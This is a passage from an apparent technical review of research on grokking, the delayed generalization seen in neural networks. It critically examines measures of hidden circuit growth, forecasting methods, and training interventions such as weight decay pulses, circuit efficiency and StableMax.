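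The correct answers form a checkerboard on the 48 × 48 grid of inputs. To compute restricted loss, Lin and Wang kept only the checkerboard part of the logits and their overall mean. To compute excluded loss, they removed the checkerboard part and measured how well the remaining logits fitted the training pairs.

They applied these measures to four runs. Restricted loss stayed near chance for thousands of epochs and started falling only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. They were evaluating test performance every 25 epochs at that stage, so the lead was about two evaluations. Excluded loss kept falling during the plateau and rose only around the time of generalization, whereas in modular addition it had risen thousands of epochs before generalization. They also measured the checkerboard's share of the Fourier energy in the last hidden layer's activity, which stayed near zero until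 generalization began.

These four runs were not typical of the task. Of 1,000 runs, 177 reached a final test accuracy of at least 95%, and 105 met all the criteria for clear grokking, which required at least 5,000 epochs between fitting the training data and reaching 60% test accuracy, and a rise from 55% to 75% in under 1,000 epochs. These criteria would exclude a run in which the rule grew early enough to raise test accuracy gradually. The four runs show that a long plateau can pass with almost no measurable growth of the rule in the output, but not how common this is.

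The rule may not have grown gradually in these networks. Restricted loss is quite sensitive here because there are only two possible answers. If the checkerboard part gave every pair a margin of just 0.1, restricted loss would already have fallen from 0.693 to 0.644. The checkerboard part must have contributed very little to the output for most of the plateau.

Growth may also have taken place where these measures could not detect it. The checkerboard is the product of two simpler patterns, the parity of the first number and the parity of the second. The early layers could learn which numbers are odd long before the later layers combine the two patterns. Neither the output nor the checkerboard share in the last hidden layer would show that early learning.

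Depth could hide growth in another way. If the rule's contribution to the output is the product of the strengths of five layers of weights, then when each layer is at half its final strength, the contribution is only 1/32 of its final size. When each is at 80%, it is about a third. Steady growth in each layer would then look like a late jump in the output, much as it does in the model by Barak's group.

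Lin and Wang also measured how far all the weights had moved from their starting values, and this distance levelled off early. This is weak evidence about the rule. At their settings, weight decay halves a weight in about 140 updates if nothing else changes it, so the starting values soon have almost no influence. In a larger set of 30 runs, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its initial plateau value. Under these two conditions, the distance from the start stays roughly constant even if the weights are being substantially reorganized.

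Lin and Wang found that brief changes in weight decay, made thousands of epochs before generalization, shifted its timing in an orderly way. This suggests that some lasting internal change had occurred, though not necessarily growth of the rule. Tracking the parity of each number separately in the first hidden layer would be a more direct test. If those patterns grew during the plateau, the null result would come from measuring too late in the computation. If they also stayed near zero, the case that the rule formed late and quickly would be much stronger.

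## Measures that do not require knowing the algorithm

Only someone who already knows what the finished network computes can build a measure like restricted loss. Such measures are therefore limited to a few well-understood tasks and prone to errors of hindsight, such as omitting a key frequency. Some researchers have looked for measures that need only the network's internal activity and the correct answers. These apply to any classification task, including ones where nobody has found a circuit. They are less specific, though, since memorization can also make a network's internal activity more orderly.

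### Splitting the network at its last layer

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, divide a network into an encoder and a readout. The encoder is everything up to the last hidden layer. It turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, the input's features. The readout is the final table of weights $W$, which turns the features into logits:

$$f(x) = W\phi(x).$$

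A network can fail on unseen inputs because its features do not group those inputs by answer, or because its readout uses well-grouped features poorly. Researchers can tell these cases apart with a linear probe, which involves freezing the encoder, training a new readout on the training examples and testing it on unseen ones. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used such a probe when they refitted the output layer.

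A probe finds a good boundary between answers if there is one. Chou and colleagues rely more on the critical dimension, which measures how easy such boundaries are to find. The features of all inputs with the same answer form a cloud of points. The researchers project the clouds for two answers onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and check whether a flat boundary still separates them. The critical dimension is roughly the number of dimensions at which the clouds stay separable half the time, so a lower value means the answers are easier to separate.

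Two bell-shaped clouds of points lie in a plane, centred at −2 and 2 on the horizontal axis, each with a horizontal standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is the vertical axis, which puts 97.7% of the points on the correct side however tall the clouds are. When the points are projected onto a line at 45 degrees, the best cut on that line still gets 97.7% right if the clouds have a vertical standard deviation of 0.1, but only 58% if it is 10. An ideal probe would score both pairs of clouds the same, but the flatter pair has the lower critical dimension.

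Chou and colleagues trained a transformer and a network without attention on each of three tasks: addition modulo 113, composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity with 40 signs. They ran each combination three times. For the first two tasks, they dated the onset of grokking to the point where test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum and stayed above it. For parity, where guessing already scores 50%, they used a threshold of 60% accuracy. In every combination, part of the fall in critical dimension came before onset, roughly 20 to 80% of it for training inputs and 5 to 50% for unseen inputs.

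The figures for unseen inputs matter more, since a network can group its training inputs by answer just by memorizing them. The count also starts at the beginning of training, so it includes any improvement made while the network was still fitting the training data. At the bottom of the range, 95% of the improvement on unseen inputs came after test accuracy had started to rise. The evidence is enough to reject a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account by Kumar and colleagues, in which features stay almost fixed until grokking begins. But it is not strong evidence that most of the useful change happens on the plateau for every task.

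### Where the memorization is

Chou and colleagues also claim that the readout favours the training data during the plateau. Their evidence comes from the last-layer kernel, a table $K$ whose entry for two inputs is $\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$, the similarity of their features. The kernel aligns well with the labels when inputs with the same answer have similar features and inputs with different answers do not.

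Alignment has a direct meaning for training in an idealized case. Suppose we freeze the features, start a new readout at zero and train it by gradient descent on the squared error. If the features and labels are centred, the loss initially falls at the rate

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(Y K Y^{\top}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $Y$ is the table of correct answers. Alignment is this quantity divided by the overall sizes of the two tables, so simply scaling up the features does not change it.

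In the permutation network without attention, alignment on training inputs rose well above alignment on unseen ones. The gap peaked about when the network finished fitting its training data, then shrank towards zero as test accuracy rose. The other combinations broadly followed this pattern, and the gap was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. Most of those runs had more training data, which would shrink the gap anyway. The cleanest comparison is the transformer on modular addition, where both versions trained on 60% of the pairs for 500 epochs and differed only in the initial scale of the output and the learning rate.

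The higher alignment on training inputs than on unseen ones does show memorization, but probably not in the readout, since the readout weights $W$ do not appear in $K$. The gap means that the encoder has grouped the training inputs by answer better than the unseen ones, so at least part of the memorizing solution is in the encoder. It is therefore too simple to say that a slow encoder learns the rule while a fast readout memorizes.

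### Late generalization on handwritten digits

The same measures give a very different result for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark reported grokking on MNIST in 2022, using unusually large initial weights and only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues reproduced the effect by multiplying the initial weights by six and training for 200,000 epochs. Test accuracy rose late, as in modular addition, but only to about 80%.

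Before that rise, the features got worse, as the linear probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, so the network's readout was overfitting the training images. When Chou and colleagues used ordinary initial weights, 10,000 images and 1,000 epochs, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared. They conclude that the original case is spurious, caused by a training set-up that damages the features and miscalibrates the readout.

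That control changed three things at once, so it cannot show which of them caused the delay. An unusual set-up is a weak reason to dismiss a case, because grokking in modular addition also needs a restricted training set. A better argument is that features improve during the plateau in the arithmetic tasks but deteriorate on MNIST, although the accuracy curves look alike. A late rise in test accuracy, even a real one, is therefore poor evidence that a generalizing circuit was growing beforehand.

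### Grokking without a neural network

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) reports grokking in a system without neurons, gradient descent or weight decay. The system, called a recursive feature machine, is a type of kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training input. Kernel machines ordinarily use a fixed similarity function, but this one learns its own.

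For modular addition with modulus 61, the input is a list of 122 zeros and ones, with a single one marking $a$ in the first half and another marking $b$ in the second. The similarity of two inputs is

$$k(x,x') = \big(x^{\top} M x'\big)^2,$$

where $M$ is a table that starts as the identity. At that stage $x^{\top}x'$ just counts the numbers that two pairs share in the same position. The pairs (3, 5) and (4, 4) have the same sum but a similarity of zero, so an example of one says nothing about the other.

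Each iteration fits the training data exactly with the current $M$, then measures how strongly the fitted predictions $f$ respond to each direction in the input. The result is the average gradient outer product,

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_j)\,\nabla f(x_j)^{\top}.$$

Only the square root of $G$ carries over to the next iteration, where it becomes the new $M$. Directions that influenced the predictions therefore get more weight in the next fit.

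The training loss is zero at every iteration, so it cannot be used to track progress. Test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed high and constant for about the first eight iterations, then both improved sharply. Averaging the squared error over 61 outputs could have hidden an earlier improvement in the correct one, so Mallinar and colleagues also measured the error on the correct output alone. It stayed flat for just as long.

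Meanwhile, $M$ was changing steadily. In the finished machine, the part of $M$ that relates $a$ to $b$ is striped, meaning that each entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers, or only on their sum. Mallinar and colleagues measured the variation within the stripes relative to the size of the entries. This measure, the circulant deviation, is zero for perfect stripes. It decreased almost linearly over the first ten iterations, most of which fell on the plateau. Their other measure, the similarity between the current $G$ and the final one, also improved from early on.

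This is unusually clear evidence that structure can grow while both test accuracy and test loss stay flat. The stripes were also sufficient for learning. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random striped matrix, an ordinary kernel machine learned the task without any iterations and did better than the recursive machine.

Both measures still rely on hindsight. Mallinar and colleagues found the stripes by looking at the finished matrix, and for multiplication they appear only after the numbers are reordered by their discrete logarithms. The similarity measure works for any task but needs the final $G$. The procedure involves no randomness once the training set is fixed, so the earlier worry about random walks does not apply, but any process that converges will come to resemble its final state. The circulant deviation is stronger evidence because it tracks a pattern that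 is useful for the task.

They then trained a neural network with one hidden layer on half of the pairs. For 5 to 10 epochs, or roughly 300 to 600 updates, their two measures improved while the test loss did not. Similarity to the final $G$ rose from the start, but for addition and subtraction the circulant deviation began to improve only after a delay. The case for steady growth is therefore weaker in the network than in the kernel machine.

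Mallinar and colleagues argue that no general explanation of grokking can depend on weight size or competition between circuits, since their machine groks without either. This argument assumes that grokking has one cause. The MNIST case and the linear models of Levi and colleagues suggest that similar accuracy curves can have different causes, so cleanup may still explain the timing in Nanda and colleagues' networks.

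As the kernel machine's training set grew, final test accuracy rose fairly sharply at around 25% of the table, but final test loss improved gradually. During a run, test accuracy and test loss both changed sharply over iterations.

### From an early sign to a forecast

A measure can easily correlate with generalization, because almost anything that rises throughout training will. Some measures, such as the critical dimension and the circulant deviation, also move before test performance does, to varying degrees. Forecasting is harder still, because it requires predicting during the plateau, without the finished network, when test performance will improve.

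Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes the inter/intra-class distance ratio. It uses the features of unseen inputs, averaged separately for each answer. The ratio is the mean squared distance between these averages, divided by the mean squared distance of each input's features from the average for its answer. Golwala records the ratio at step 3,000 and raises a flag when it exceeds 2.5 times that value. He dates grokking to the first check at which test accuracy exceeds 95%.

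| Setting | Flag | 95% accuracy | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 97, mean of 8 runs | 4,150 | 5,100 | 950 |
| Addition modulo 97 | 4,000 | 4,400 | 400 |
| Division modulo 97 | 6,200 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Permutations of five objects | 5,400 | 20,200 | 14,800 |
| 20% of pairs used for training | 12,400 | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| 40% of pairs used for training | 3,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
| 50% of pairs used for training | 3,100 | 3,100 | 0 |

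In all eight multiplication runs, the flag came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy finished rising. The leads would be shorter if measured to the start of the rise. In a separate set of five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the flag was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, so the improvement was already visible in most of them. The ratio also requires unseen inputs with known answers, which could be used to compute test accuracy directly.

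With larger training sets, the flag came late or gave no advance warning. Golwala attributes this to features and accuracy improving together when data are plentiful. The fixed baseline is at least part of the problem, because these networks reached 95% accuracy at about step 3,000, when the method was only starting to take measurements. A user would need to know roughly when accuracy will rise before choosing a suitable baseline.

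The false-alarm rate is unknown because every network left to train normally generalized. Measuring it would require runs that never generalize, such as most of Lin and Wang's parity-matching runs.

In the eight multiplication runs, adding the average lead of 950 steps to the flag predicts the date with a standard error of about 250 steps. Always guessing the average date, 5,100, gives an error of about 470. So the flag roughly halves the uncertainty, but only if we already know the average lead for the same task. The lead from one task can't be used for another, since it was 400 steps for addition and 14,800 for permutations. Golwala acknowledges that the flag does not predict how long full generalization will take.

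Golwala also reports that the variance of the ratio fell 1,696-fold after grokking, and takes this as evidence of a phase transition. The accompanying figures don't support the reported fall. The standard deviation fell from 122% of the mean to 62%, so the variance rose if the mean more than doubled, and the method is meant to detect large rises in the ratio.

### Language models during pretraining

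Large language models usually see most of their training text only once, so grokking in its original sense hardly applies to them. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for something similar in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized from the point where the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. Li and colleagues recognize that a model can have a low loss on text it has not yet seen. Some of what they count as memorization would therefore count as generalization in the arithmetic experiments.

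They lightly trained the checkpoints further to follow instructions, then tested them on mathematics, programming, common-sense and chemistry questions. They report "local" grokking rather than a single delayed leap across the whole test set. When they matched groups of training texts with groups of similar test questions, accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off.

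Much of that jump comes from how they grouped the test questions. Each group contains the questions that the model began to answer consistently correctly at the same checkpoint. The model got all of them wrong at the checkpoint before, so the group's accuracy has to jump even if the model's overall accuracy is improving at a constant rate. They also concentrated on texts memorized early, which leaves more time for the model to learn the matching questions afterwards.

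Each layer of OLMoE contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Li and colleagues listed the main experts that each text used, layer by layer, and counted the edits needed to turn one text's list into another's. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, their lists became more alike, mostly in the early layers, but less alike in the last layer.

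The average number of edits correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four subjects, far more strongly than training or validation loss did. But Li and colleagues calculated these correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so they cannot show whether the measure changes before accuracy does. They also rest on very few points. The rank correlations for mathematics are the values one would get from four checkpoints with one tie, and the number of training steps would probably correlate just as well.

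In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) describe an abrupt change in the vocabulary of a 3.6-million-parameter model. The change does not show in the model's loss curves. It happens early in training, as the model begins to produce whole words, and involves no delayed generalization. Testing for hidden growth in a language model would require closely spaced checkpoints and groups of questions chosen before looking at when the model learned to answer them.

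## Experiments that change the training

A measure that changes before test performance does may have nothing to do with the timing of generalization. To test a suspected cause, researchers change it, hold everything else fixed, and see whether generalization comes earlier, later or not at all. If it comes earlier, the rule may have grown faster or the memorized answers may have faded faster, and timing alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

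### Weight decay, data and dropout

Nanda and colleagues ran the basic controls on their one-layer transformer. Without weight decay, the network never generalized and its excluded loss did not rise. Lowering the weight decay from 1 to 0.3 delayed generalization, and raising it to 3 brought it forward. (The average times in their text run the other way, but the plotted curves show stronger weight decay working faster.)

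The amount of data had a larger effect. With 10% or 20% of the addition table, the network did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it generalized after a delay, and with 60% or more it generalized immediately. The training loss fell about equally fast in every case, so the speed of memorization cannot explain the differences in delay.

Changing the modulus also changes the number of pairs. At modulus 53, 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs, and networks with the usual weight decay of 1 never generalized, but those with weight decay of 5 did after a delay. At modulus 401, networks trained on 20% of the table, about 32,000 pairs, generalized at once, while those trained on 10% never did. Nanda and colleagues found no setting at this modulus that produced a delay. A long plateau seems to occur only when the training set is large enough for the network to learn the rule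 eventually, but small enough for it to memorize the pairs first.

Dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each update, can replace weight decay. All three runs with 20% dropout and all three with 50% generalized late. An $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight, did not work at any of the three strengths Nanda and colleagues tried. They suspect that it pushes the network to use few neurons, while the rotation algorithm needs many. But Lin and Wang observed grokking with an $\ell_1$ penalty in a differently built network for addition modulo 97, so the failure is not general.

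The dropout networks also generalized without the tidy structure of the main run. With 20% dropout, the networks used eight or nine frequencies, and their embeddings were far less concentrated on particular frequencies. The rotation formula explained only 71 to 74% of the variance in their logits, compared with 95% in the main run. They still answered about 99.6% of test pairs correctly. Some of the sparsity that rises during cleanup may therefore result from weight decay without contributing to generalization.

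### Circuit efficiency

These controls leave open why weight decay should favour the rule, and why it does so only with enough data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an answer that makes new predictions. They treat training with weight decay as minimizing

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the weight decay and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Once every training answer is right, the first term favours larger logits and the second favours smaller weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one, even when both answer every training pair correctly.

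A memorizing solution has to store almost every new training pair, so it needs larger weights to produce the same logits as the training set grows. A generalizing circuit already works on the new pairs, so its weights don't need to grow. Memorization should therefore be more efficient on very small training sets, and the generalizing circuit should be more efficient above some critical dataset size.

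The theory predicts a delay only if the generalizing circuit is both more efficient than the memorizing circuit and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed that these conditions are sufficient in a simulation with two lookup tables, one correct on all pairs and the other correct only on training pairs. The strength of each table is the product of two trainable numbers. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, so a table whose numbers start small strengthens slowly at first and then speeds up.

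In Varma and colleagues' simulation, the memorizing table needs twice the weight norm for the same logits, which makes its penalty four times as large. If the two tables' penalties add up, the total penalty for any given logit at the simulation's settings is lowest when eight ninths of the logit comes from the generalizing table. Test loss fell late, as in grokking, and the generalizing table grew noticeably only from about step 2,500. When they made that table the less efficient one, test loss never fell. When they let both tables learn at the same speed, the delay disappeared.

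To test the theory in real networks, the researchers first trained networks that could only memorize, using random answers for the training pairs so that there was no rule to learn. For comparison, they trained networks on large parts of the real table and kept those in which more than 95% of the logits' size came from the rotation waves. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logit, while the generalizing networks did not. The results varied a lot with the random initialization, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones.

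Varma and colleagues also followed one ordinary run, measuring how much of the correct logit came from the rotation waves. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the contributions of the waves and of the rest of the network both grew while the weight norm fell. By about step 1,500, the waves contributed more than the rest of the network, but the test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. The measure includes all 56 frequencies, so it doesn't depend on choosing frequencies in hindsight. However, it counts some memorization as part of the circuit. For a pure lookup table covering 30% of the pairs, it would attribute about 30% of the correct logit to the waves. The run therefore supports early growth of the circuit, but exactly when the waves' contribution became the larger one is uncertain.

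### Losing the rule again

The most distinctive prediction is that a network can lose a rule it has learned, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking". They trained networks on the full addition table modulo 113 until the networks answered every pair correctly, then continued training on a small part of the table. Nothing in the smaller training set contradicted the rule, but when the set was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

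The theory also implies that the strength of the weight decay should not change which kind of circuit is more efficient, because it affects both. As expected, final test accuracy depended on the size of the smaller training set but hardly at all on the weight decay, both for addition and for most of nine other tasks. The results at modulus 53, where stronger weight decay turned failure into generalization, seem to conflict with this, but the networks with weaker decay may have needed more time.

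Final test accuracy changed steeply with the size of the smaller training set, but the balance between the circuits changed smoothly. As the set grew, the ratio of the rotation waves' contribution to the rest rose steadily over six orders of magnitude. Accuracy can make a smooth change across settings look abrupt, just as it can during training.

Varma and colleagues also looked for "semi-grokking", a late rise to middling test accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The theory allows this but does not require it, since training could also settle on one circuit alone. They trained 200 randomly initialized networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, or 12 to 16% of the table. At least six ended at middling accuracy. Many others stayed there for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One run, picked as an example, reached 55% accuracy around epoch 8 million and full accuracy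 around epoch 18 million.

Training time matters for any claim about a boundary. Nanda and colleagues stopped their runs on 20% of the table after 40,000 epochs, but some of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained on less data generalized only after hundreds of times as many epochs.

A network's initial weights also affect how much data it needs. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70% test accuracy, while networks that had first learned the full table kept about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

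Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) claim in *When Data Falls Short* that a network can generalize from less than the critical amount of data, which they put at about 25% of the table. They first trained a "teacher" transformer on 35% of the pairs modulo 113. They then trained a "student" on 20% of the pairs modulo 107, partly on the correct answers and partly to imitate the teacher's output probabilities. The student generalized quickly, with or without weight decay. Without the teacher, networks failed to generalize within 30,000 iterations.

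For modulus 107, 20% of the table is about 2,290 pairs, more than Varma and colleagues used in any of their 200 runs. Grokking may therefore have been possible without the teacher, but only after a much longer delay. The teacher also supplied information that the training pairs did not contain, so the experiment does not show that a network can learn the rule from so little data alone.

Efficiency explains which solution a network ends up with better than it explains when the network switches to it. Varma and colleagues don't know why networks learn generalizing circuits more slowly than memorizing ones, or why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. Networks also sometimes grok without weight decay, and they suggest that gradient descent has another bias with a similar effect. Their theory is compatible with gradual growth of the generalizing circuit but does not require that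 growth to be steady.

### Brief changes in weight decay

Changing weight decay for a whole run affects every stage of training. Lin and Wang instead changed it for only 500 epochs and varied when the change began. From each starting point, they made ten copies of the complete training state, including the optimizer's memory and the random-number generator. They raised weight decay by 0.05 to 0.25 in five copies and lowered it by the same amounts in the other five. After 500 epochs, they restored the original value and recorded when each copy generalized.

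These "pulses" are small. The normal weight decay was between 1.5 and 5, depending on the task. At the learning rate used, the strongest positive pulse would leave a weight about 12% smaller than it would be without the pulse, and the weakest about 2.5% smaller. These figures assume nothing else affects the weight.

Lin and Wang applied the method to 30 runs of the parity-matching task, 24 of sparse parity and 16 of addition modulo 67. They tried 23,926 starting points in these 70 runs, which gave 239,260 branches. For the two parity tasks they selected runs with a long plateau and a clean rise, but for modular addition they used every run.

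In the main example, a parity-matching network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Pulses of higher or lower weight decay early in the plateau changed when the network generalized, but not consistently. A slightly stronger pulse could delay generalization where a weaker one had brought it forward. From around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, more weight decay brought generalization forward, less delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90% test accuracy, while its test accuracy was still at chance.

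A slow decline in the weight norm does not seem to explain the change. In the parity-matching runs, the norm was almost constant during the plateau. Lin and Wang divided each plateau into short stages and found almost no correlation between changes in the norm and changes in how closely the effects followed the dose. Weight decay still shrank the weights at every update, but the updates from the loss roughly offset the shrinkage. On the other two tasks, the norm fell more clearly before generalization.

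They also tested whether a pulse led to a different solution. They took the weights of the undisturbed network and of a branch when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss at 51 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. A barrier separates the two solutions if the loss along this path rises well above a linear interpolation between its end values. Early pulses often produced large barriers. With later pulses, the barriers shrank towards zero, but the time of generalization still shifted in order of dose.

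Late pulses also leave less time for small differences to grow, which alone could shrink the barriers. Lin and Wang checked this in three runs by comparing pulses that began only 500 epochs apart. In a two-dimensional projection, the branches from the earlier pulses moved away from the undisturbed run, while those from the later pulses largely followed it for thousands of epochs. Lack of time is therefore a less likely explanation. But the comparison is partly circular, because Lin and Wang placed the later pulse at the first point where the effects were ordered and the earlier one just before it.

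Together, the ordered responses and the shrinking barriers are good evidence that the dynamics changed during the plateau. Later in the plateau, small disturbances mostly changed how soon a network reached a solution and had less influence on which solution it reached. Lin and Wang connect this with theories in which weight decay slowly moves a network along solutions that all fit the training data.

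None of this shows a generalizing circuit growing. Suppose a network is already on a fixed route to a solution and weight decay controls its speed. A stronger pulse of weight decay would then make the network generalize earlier, whether the rule forms steadily along the route or only in the last 50 epochs. The pulse might also only wear away memorized answers, with the rule forming afterwards. In the parity-matching runs where Lin and Wang measured restricted loss, that measure gave almost no early sign of the rule.

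The barriers also do not always fall at the same time as the effects become ordered. In modular addition, they were low well before then. With the $\ell_1$ penalty, the test-loss barriers were close to zero for most of the scan, but a clear ordering by dose appeared only shortly before generalization. Researchers cannot use the method as a warning during training, because they can see whether the effects are ordered only after the branches have generalized.

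### Rounding errors and growing logits

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that networks without weight decay often fail to generalize because of rounding errors. Computing the cross-entropy loss requires adding the exponentials of all the logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. If the correct logit exceeds every wrong one by more than about 16, the wrong answers' terms can therefore be too small to change the sum. The computed loss and the part of the gradient that would raise the correct logit are then exactly zero.

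Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the formula that turns logits into probabilities. Networks trained on modular addition can get close to this limit, as the tiny final loss in Nanda and colleagues' main run shows.

Most of their experiments used a network with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With fairly large training sets, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when softmax collapse began. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the collapse, and test accuracy rose further. In another experiment, they took a network that was generalizing and, from epoch 6,000, removed the part of the gradient that the collapse would remove. Learning stopped in much the same way.

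With 40% of the table, however, the network made no progress on unseen pairs even with the higher precision. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

For logits of 20 and −20, the exponentials differ by a factor of about $2\times10^{17}$, while the values of $s$ differ by a factor of only 441. With $s$ in place of the exponential, a change called StableMax, the network generalized after a delay, still without weight decay. Its weight norm grew substantially during training, so a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking. Its output weights also concentrated on a few frequencies, which suggests that the periodic structure can form without weight decay, though Prieto and colleagues describe the frequency result as very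 superficial.

The 64-bit experiment tests the role of rounding more cleanly than StableMax does, because StableMax also changes how much the network learns from answers it already gets right. With logits of 20 and −20 and only two possible answers, StableMax gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.2%, which leaves a large enough gradient for the network to keep improving. The ordinary softmax gives it about $4\times10^{-18}$, so the gradient would be tiny even in exact arithmetic. StableMax's success at 40% therefore does not show that rounding alone had prevented generalization there.

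Their explanation for the delay itself is more general. Once a network has fitted its training data, scaling up the logits lowers the loss without changing any answer, and in many networks simply making the weights larger does this. Prieto and colleagues found that updates increasingly pointed in this direction after the network had fitted its training data, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. (A value of 1 would mean exactly the same direction.)

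To test whether this scaling causes the plateau, they removed it. Their modified training rule, ⊥Grad, keeps only the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the current weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta\cdot\nabla L}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta.$$

With this rule and no weight decay, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 updates, without first overfitting. On addition, the rule also worked faster than the best weight decay setting found. This suggests that weight decay helps partly by counteracting the scaling.

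Changing how the input numbers are encoded can also remove the delay. Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-bit code instead of its own symbol, which makes the pairs harder to memorize. Training and test accuracy then rose together. The arithmetic was the same, so the rule alone can't explain the long plateau in the standard task.

These results are strong evidence that a long plateau is not simply the time a network needs to build the algorithm. They do not rule out a circuit growing alongside the scaling during an ordinary plateau, because at a cosine similarity of 0.9, about 44% of the length of each update lies in other directions. Prieto and colleagues did not track restricted loss, and they leave the suddenness of the final improvement to future work.

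### Slingshots, synchronization and weight norm

Thilak and colleagues (2022) offered another explanation for grokking without weight decay. As Nanda and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues describe it, training with adaptive optimizers such as Adam can produce loss spikes called slingshots, which sometimes come before generalization. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. If the gradients stay near zero for a while, the estimate shrinks, and the next sizeable gradient can cause a very large step.

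Thilak and colleagues found that increasing $\epsilon$ stopped both the slingshots and grokking. This is consistent with slingshots causing generalization, but a large $\epsilon$ also makes ordinary steps very small when gradients are tiny, and Prieto and colleagues found that this alone can end learning early. An experiment that suppressed only the spikes would be more informative.

Slingshots are not necessary when there is weight decay, since many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks generalized without them. Nanda and colleagues also produced slingshots in a one-layer network by lowering the precision of the loss calculation. Prieto and colleagues suggest that rounding errors set off the slingshots, which then move the network away from softmax collapse and let it continue learning, though they regard this as an open question.

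In *Circuit synchronization precedes generalization*, Sivasankar (2026) argues that the network's Fourier structure plays a causal role. Khanh and colleagues (2026) state their claim in their title, *The weight norm sets the grokking timescale*. Lin and Wang cite both as experiments that change the training conditions persistently, whereas their own experiments use brief pulses.

A persistent change to training can show that a condition affects when a model generalizes, but it can act on memorization, circuit growth and cleanup at once. To show that synchronization causes generalization, an experiment would have to change how well the parts of the circuit fit together without changing their strength or the amount of memorization. Otherwise, synchronization might only accompany the real cause.

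The weight norm has a similar problem, and existing results limit how widely it could explain when networks generalize. If generalization began only once the norm fell to some level, the norm would have to fall first. In the parity-matching runs, it stayed nearly constant until the test loss began to improve. In the experiments with StableMax, and in those of Singh and colleagues, it rose while the networks learned to generalize. Singh and colleagues claim to refute the link between grokking and a cleanup phase driven by weight decay. Their results show that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary, but they used StableMax and a teacher, so cleanup may still determine when the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied generalize. The norm could also determine the length of the delay among networks that differ only in the size of their initial weights or the strength of their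 weight decay.

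## Mathematical models of gradual and abrupt grokking

A single equation shows how growth that never pauses can look sudden. Let $a$ be the strength of a useful feature inside a network, where 0 means absent and 1 means fully learned, and suppose that

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(1-a), \qquad a(0) = 0.000001.$$

If the network's error is $(1-a)^2$, training goes as follows:

| Time | Strength $a$ | $\log_{10} a$ | Error |
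|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | −6.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | −4.3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.003 | −2.5 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.14 | −0.9 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.55 | −0.3 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The feature's strength reaches one half at time 6.9 and climbs from 10% to 90% in 2.2 time units. But its logarithm rises at a nearly constant rate from the start and slows only when the feature is almost learned. By time 4, the strength has grown about 3,000-fold, while the error has fallen by less than 1%.

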